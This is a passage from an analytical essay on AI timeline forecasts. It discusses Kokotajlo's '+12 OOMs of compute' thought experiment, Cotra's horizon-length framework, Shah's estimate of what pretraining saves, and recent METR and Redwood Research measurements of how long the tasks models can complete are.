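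For comparison, he found that her median would move only to about 2045 if computing prices kept falling at their older, faster rate. So he set aside his many smaller disagreements with her draft and wrote about this one.

He considered ten years a conservative figure. The method puts a lot of probability just below 10^35 and very little just above it, and there's no reason for the probability to drop so sharply at that point. A smoother curve with 80% below 10^35 would put more probability on smaller amounts, and hence on earlier dates.

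### Inputs and outcomes

A reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where Kokotajlo posted the piece, liked the question much more than the examples. The reviewer argued that forecasters who ask only how much computation a technology needs are assuming that building it is a sensible use of that computation, when there may be an easier way to get the same result. But the reviewer objected that the five projects describe their inputs and leave the reader to imagine the results. Skunkworks, for example, seemed to the reviewer to say only that more computation would presumably help with engineering simulations.

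The reviewer also scaled the evolutionary part of Amp(GPT-7) down to GPT-3's training budget. That budget would allow runs of about one subjective day, with 1,600 bureaucracies over 1,600 generations. Nobody had tried this. If that is because 1,600 generations are too few, why should 50,000 be enough?

Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued for the projects in more detail. He had left the arguments out partly for lack of space and partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for very powerful AI. That unease was also why he chose twelve orders of magnitude rather than six. He had hoped critics would explain why a particular design would fail. That hope is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the reviewer. The plan includes 50,000 generations because the budget allows them, and *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* doesn't connect that number to any ability.

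Someone who worked in aerospace had a more specific doubt about Skunkworks. Engineers often lack good experimental data, for example on how fuel sloshes in zero gravity, and a faster computer can't supply it. Kokotajlo basically accepted this. He still expected the simulations to become more useful, but didn't know whether they would become useful enough to transform anything.

### The worm

Shah objected to Neuromorph by pointing to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. By Kokotajlo's figures, simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would take 3×10^17 FLOP, or about $3 of computation. Yet as far as Shah knew, nobody had produced a simulation as impressive as a worm, so he questioned why the same method should be expected to work for a human brain.

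Kokotajlo replied that Neuromorph was the least likely of the five to work, though he still gave it more than 50% because it only had to produce something that learns, not copy anyone's mind. He also thought that worms might be harder to simulate per neuron than people. Every worm has the same 302 neurons in the same places, so its genes could give each neuron separate instructions, but human genes can't do that for billions of neurons. Shah was mostly unconvinced. He said that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the search would cost only $300, and that researchers had already tried a genetic algorithm on the problem, though probably a smaller one.

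More generally, Shah expected any such project to run into details that nobody had specified, such as how to connect the neurons or feed information into them. He thought a search over all the possibilities would quickly exhaust even this budget. Rebutting his examples one by one wouldn't change his mind, because he thought people find the difficult details only by trying to build the thing. Kokotajlo answered that neural networks "want to work", as he had heard people say, and that the search should at least find something as good as existing networks of the same size. But he lowered his confidence in Neuromorph somewhat.

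Shah said he felt much the same about the other four projects. But the objection is far weaker against Amp(GPT-7), because by 2021 language models already worked and had improved steadily as they grew. Engineers would still have had to discover how to make the bureaucracies work, but they would have started with a system that could already write and follow instructions. Some of that design is now common practice, such as the notes GPT-6 Astra writes for itself.

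Other readers agreed more with Kokotajlo. Nearly everyone who answered the poll under his essay sided with him, which surprised him, though they were not a random sample. Joe Carlsmith, who had written a report on how much computation the brain performs, gave 65% for twelve extra orders of magnitude and 25% for six. Kokotajlo thought this meant Carlsmith would give 50% for about ten. He entered that figure into a later model of AI progress and got a date of 2033.

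### How the question looks now

The thought experiment makes a good case that Cotra's 10^38 FLOP is an estimate for one particular way of using long horizons, in which a brain-sized network gets nearly all its useful feedback from episodes that last about a year. A forecast should give some weight to other ways of using computation, though the thought experiment doesn't establish that any of them would work. Five projects that each had an independent 50% chance of failure would all fail only 3% of the time, but if Shah was right, they could easily all fail for the same kind of reason. As Kokotajlo said, the step from "these sound powerful" to a probability of 80% or 90% is mostly intuition.

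Another commenter, Abram Demski, asked how the scenario could support early dates if computation grew by only two orders of magnitude a decade. Kokotajlo replied that the essay was about how much computation transformative AI would need, not when it would arrive, but that he expected faster growth because companies would spend more. He was confident that transformative AI would come by 2030 if six extra orders of magnitude were enough, and thought it probably would if eight were enough.

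He was right to expect faster growth. If growth continues at 10.7 times a year, the largest training runs will reach the equivalent of 10^35 FLOP in about 2031. That won't fully test his answer, because much of the growth comes from better algorithms, which his scenario deliberately leaves out.

During 2020, before he published the thought experiment, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything fell from about 2050 to 2030. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he now leads, his median reached 2027 in late 2022 but had moved later again, to the end of 2030, by January 2026. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably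 arrive in 2027, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical pace. At the growth rate above, such an AI would arrive at around 10^31 FLOP, Cotra's median for short horizons.

The group's forecasts no longer use effective horizon length. Its model, like Cotra's, still uses the amount of computation that a given ability requires. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates that amount from METR's task time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers.

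## Whether pretraining and a little fine-tuning can replace long-horizon training

Kokotajlo's GPT-7 would have learned nearly everything from prediction before anyone scored its first long run. Shah had a more ordinary version of the same idea, in which developers pretrain a model on text and then fine-tune it on the long task they care about. If pretraining has already taught the model most of what the task requires, fine-tuning needs few episodes, so the average horizon over all of training stays short even though the task is long.

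Cotra had described much the same method for a customer-service system in 2020. Developers would train a language model on internet text, then on transcripts of real calls, and finally with reinforcement learning from people's ratings. She thought this would probably work for calls lasting a few minutes, but it is much less obvious that it works for jobs lasting months.

### How a few long episodes change the average

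Cotra described three ways that feedback at different timescales might average out. In the most optimistic, the model learns concepts from prediction that carry over to almost everything else, and long episodes add very little to the compute needed for training.

In the most pessimistic case, a fixed share of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%, has to come from long episodes, because the model can't learn certain skills any other way. A year is about 3×10^7 seconds, so if 1% of the data points last a year, the average is at least 3×10^5 seconds, or three and a half days. By the rule of thumb of H × 10^30, training would then take 3×10^35 FLOP, ten times Cotra's median for the medium band. To bring the average down to 32 seconds, the middle of the short band, only one data point in a million could last a year. But a brain-sized model needs about ten trillion data points, so even that share would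 allow fine-tuning on ten million year-long episodes.

Cotra's third picture is a compromise, in which short skills partly carry over to longer ones. Take ten timescales, from 1 second up to 10^9 seconds (about 32 years), each ten times longer than the one before. A share q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, a share q of the remainder goes to the next, and so on, until the longest timescale gets whatever is left. The average horizon is then

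> H = Σ q(1 − q)^n × 10^n, for n from 0 to 8, plus (1 − q)^9 × 10^9

Cotra gave the results for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8. The other two rows follow from the same formula.

| q | Average horizon | Share of data at the longest timescale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 years | 13% |
| 0.5 | 25 days | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes | 1 in 2 million |
| 0.9 | 9 seconds | 1 in a billion |

With each step up, an episode gets ten times longer and its share of the data is multiplied by 1 − q. If q is below 0.9, the longer episodes contribute more to the total than the shorter ones, even though they are rarer. Cotra had no measurement of q. She at first leaned towards the pessimistic picture, then became very uncertain. She said that different intuitions about this question explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

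### Does the horizon belong to the task or to the training?

Shah and Kokotajlo meant different things by horizon length. In a discussion under one of his essays, Kokotajlo said he was impressed by how much GPT-3 had learned despite its very short horizon. Shah replied that horizon length is a property of a task, not of a model. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, so it had seen over 100 million examples of that length in training. Shah thought it made sense within Cotra's framework that such a model would do well on some tasks with horizons in the thousands of tokens.

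Kokotajlo quoted Cotra's definition of horizon length, the amount of data it takes on average to tell whether a small change to the model improves it. He took this to mean the subjective seconds per sample in an actual training run. Shah conceded that the wording supported Kokotajlo, but thought this was because Cotra had assumed that developers would train the model on a single transformative task. The two readings agree in that case, but differ when developers pretrain a model on one task and use it for another.

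Shah still wanted the task-based reading. He argued that a forecast should give different dates for a model that summarises text and one that works as a personal assistant, even if both start from the same pretrained model. Horizon length was the only number in Cotra's model that could produce different dates for the two.

Kokotajlo's reading is the right one for estimating the cost of training, because developers pay for the experience a model actually goes through. But Shah was right that the estimate needs some measure of the task's difficulty. For a pretrained model, that measure would be the number of long episodes it still needs after pretraining.

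Their forecasts differed less than this suggests. Kokotajlo gave short, medium and long horizons 50%, 20% and 10%, not far from Shah's 30%, 40% and 10%. When each put all the weight on short horizons in his own version of Cotra's model, Shah got a median of 2041 and Kokotajlo got 2031. They had also changed other settings, which evidently mattered a good deal.

In 2022 Cotra gave significant weight to a separate anchor for the pretraining route, which she called GPT-N. It estimates the computation needed just to scale up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. A language model's horizon is about one second, well below 32 seconds, the middle of her short band. The anchor allows for reinforcement learning after pretraining, provided it needs far less data than pretraining does, and Cotra thought this was the most likely way for the anchor to prove correct.

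By the rule of thumb, GPT-N implies about 10^30 FLOP. After adjusting for better algorithms, the largest training runs of 2026 are roughly that large. If the anchor is right, a transformative model should be affordable about now, though Cotra's other numbers are very uncertain.

### Shah's estimate of the saving

Shah tried to work out how much pretraining would save if the transformative task really did have a long horizon. He used a scaling law for transfer from 2021, based on models that trained on text before learning to write code. It measures the benefit of pretraining as the number of extra fine-tuning examples that a model without pretraining would need to do equally well:

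> D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_T is that benefit, D_F is the number of fine-tuning examples, and N is the model's number of parameters. A bigger model benefits more from pretraining, so developers could build one larger than the task requires and use fewer long episodes to train it.

Shah supposed that the task needs 10^13 data points and has a horizon ten million times longer than that of pretraining. Take as one unit the cost of training a model of 3×10^14 parameters on a short-horizon task. Training it on the long task from scratch then costs 10^7 units. For a model c times as large, he reasoned as follows:

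1. Pretraining takes c times as much computation per data point and c^0.8 times as many data points, which comes to c^1.8 units.
2. If pretraining is to be worth 10^13 long data points, the scaling law requires 7.74×10^17 × c^−2.1 real ones.
3. At ten million times the price of a short data point, these cost 7.74×10^11 × c^−2.1 units.

> total cost = c^1.8 + 7.74×10^11 × c^−2.1

The total falls about 16-fold, to a minimum of about 6×10^5 units, when the model is 1,163 times as large. Shah had already expected pretraining to save a couple of orders of magnitude, so he hardly changed his timelines.

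A model 1,163 times as large, however, takes 1,163 times as much computation for every second of a long episode, just as it does in pretraining, and Shah seems to have included this factor in the first term but not the second. Including it in both changes c^−2.1 to c^−1.1 and makes the lowest total about 5×10^7 units, five times the computation needed to train from scratch. Enlarging the model therefore saves no computation. By the same law, pretraining a model of the original size would replace about 1.3 trillion of the ten trillion long data points, or about 13%.

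This removes an argument that fine-tuning would need little compute, but it hardly shows that the claim is false. Shah himself called the calculation "super bogus". He saw no reason why the constants for learning code after text should hold for a transformative task, and he doubted that the law would hold for such large models. He also warned that different constants could completely change the answer, and they do. If pretraining were a hundred times as useful, with a constant of 1.9 million instead of 19,000, a model of the original size would need only about six million long episodes. Training on them would take about six times as much compute as pretraining, and the saving would be more than a millionfold.

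### A test that could separate the two views

In 2022, Shah complained that people kept asking why each impressive new model hadn't shortened his timelines, without first asking what he had expected to see. A comment in reply tried to work out what evidence should count. The commenter pointed out that someone can reject very short timelines without expecting progress to stall. Models might soon do almost any short task well and still take many more years to learn to plan over months, so better scores on short tasks fit this view as well as they fit very short timelines.

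According to the commenter, it would favour the optimists if models generalised from shorter tasks to longer ones with unexpectedly little fine-tuning. The commenter admitted that this is hard to judge, because Cotra's framework already assumes some generalisation and doesn't specify how much to expect from models weaker than a human.

The commenter leaned towards Cotra's original view, arguing that if long-term planning followed easily from short-term skill, mice and bees could easily have evolved to plan, yet they didn't. Another participant answered that the comparison with evolution is weaker than it seems, because language models learn from far more varied data than any animal does.

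### Week-long tasks

METR's measurements are the obvious place to apply this test. According to Faisal, leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

The growth rate is weak evidence either way, because effective training computation has been growing about as fast. In Cotra's formula, computation is proportional to the horizon, so even a model that learned everything from long episodes could have kept this pace if its size and number of data points stayed the same.

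The level is more informative. A 40-hour week is 144,000 seconds, or roughly 430,000 tokens at reading speed. If a model had to learn everything from episodes of that length, its training would cost about 144,000 times as much as pretraining it. Even if only 1% of its data points were that long, they would cost over a thousand times as much as pretraining. It is very hard to believe that any company has spent that much more on long episodes than on pretraining. A company that spends equal amounts on the two can afford about one week-long episode for every 144,000 short data points. So the pessimistic picture, in which 1% of data points are that long, looks wrong for the tasks METR measures.

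Leading developers publish little about how long their reinforcement learning episodes are or how much computation they use, so the real balance between pretraining and reinforcement learning is uncertain, but there are signs that the episodes matter a lot. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), GPT-5 probably didn't have a much better pretrained model behind it, which suggests that OpenAI expected more from extra reinforcement learning than from extra pretraining. Developers also deliberately train models for long tasks. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a talk by Ross and Chengxi Taylor of the company General Reasoning on the algorithms, environments and computation this takes.

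One forecaster guessed that companies would double both the number of training problems and their average length every six months. The computation needed for this part of training would then grow 16-fold each year, faster than the 10.7-fold growth in effective computation. If the guess is right, long episodes will take up a growing share of training computation, and the case that a little fine-tuning is enough will weaken as tasks get longer.

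METR's horizon estimates are also less exact than they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It finds that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

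*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 40 hours might be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. This hardly affects the cost argument, which has a margin of more than a factor of a thousand.

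The kind of task matters more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's suite. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

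This failure seems to come from the difficulty of defining success rather than the length of the task, since nobody needs months to score an argument. The same difficulty makes reinforcement learning harder to use. In Cotra's terms, this still counts as a longer effective horizon, because noisy grades mean it takes more experience to tell whether a change helped. But more computation might not solve the problem if nobody can supply a reliable grade.

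### Large software projects

The longest tasks that models complete are software projects whose results are easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that by March 2026 public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such projects that didn't require many new ideas. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, while he had expected a factor of four. He thought the horizon was much shorter at 90% reliability.

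Greenblatt gave AI models two projects that would take a person between 3 and 30 years. With an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders, the models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code quality was low. On a hard AI research task, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

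His explanation is that a model can write its own tests and keep fixing whatever fails, so no single mistake ruins the project. Easy checking also makes a task easier to train on, but that seems to be the smaller part of the advantage. Greenblatt compared three kinds of task: those a model can check itself, those only its trainers can check, and those that are hard for anyone to check. He thought performance dropped more between the first and second kinds than between the second and third. If long training episodes were the main cause, models should have done almost as well on the second kind as on the first.

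A commenter proposed instead measuring these projects by the fewest hours each person would need to spend on the project if you could hire as many people as you liked. To help copy an existing program, a newcomer can pick one failing test, look at how the original behaves, fix the problem and leave. The commenter thought the horizon by this measure might be a few days or a week, and that models would do worse on work that is hard to hand over in pieces.

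Greenblatt broadly agreed. He added that a model with a one-week horizon on the new measure could still speed up AI research a lot, and that models might become unusually good at leaving notes for one another.

So these projects pass the generalisation test only in part. Skills learned in short episodes are enough to do months of work cheaply when the work consists of short steps with a check after each one. The projects provide little evidence about work in which a bad early decision is discovered only months later. For work that uses expensive resources, such as large experiments, Greenblatt doubted that companies could generally afford training episodes on the same scale as real use, though he thought skills might transfer fairly easily from cheaper tasks.

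Work inside AI companies is closer to what Cotra had in mind, and models' horizons seem to be shorter there. Greenblatt thought that horizons on randomly selected internal tasks were a half or a third as long as on METR's tasks, and that the gap wasn't growing quickly. If the gap is still that size, a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks corresponds to about 13 to 20 hours on internal ones. He also pointed out that machine learning research usually requires either expensive experiments to check an idea or good judgment in choosing and interpreting experiments, so little of it resembles the software projects that models do best.

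### How much the answer matters for the date

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander says he thinks the choice of horizon hardly matters. He argues that Cotra's highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely change her forecast. He attributes most of her error to algorithmic progress.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimise a model that doesn't exist yet. But later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 classifier was an easy task. When John Crox put newer growth figures into a 2023 successor to Cotra's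 model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander is probably right about the largest error, but the horizon still matters, since Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon medians are about seven years apart even at the current pace. He also says that METR's results rule out a horizon of seconds, because models can now do tasks that take people hours. This confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with the horizon it was trained on. If a model trained mostly on next-token feedback can do a week's work, short-horizon training looks more promising.

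He has a better argument against a horizon of years. Most projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do, and he wonders whether the average employee of an AI company stays a year. If not, a succession of shorter-term employees can evidently do the work. But each new employee arrives already able to learn the job, an ability Cotra thought might take long episodes to train.
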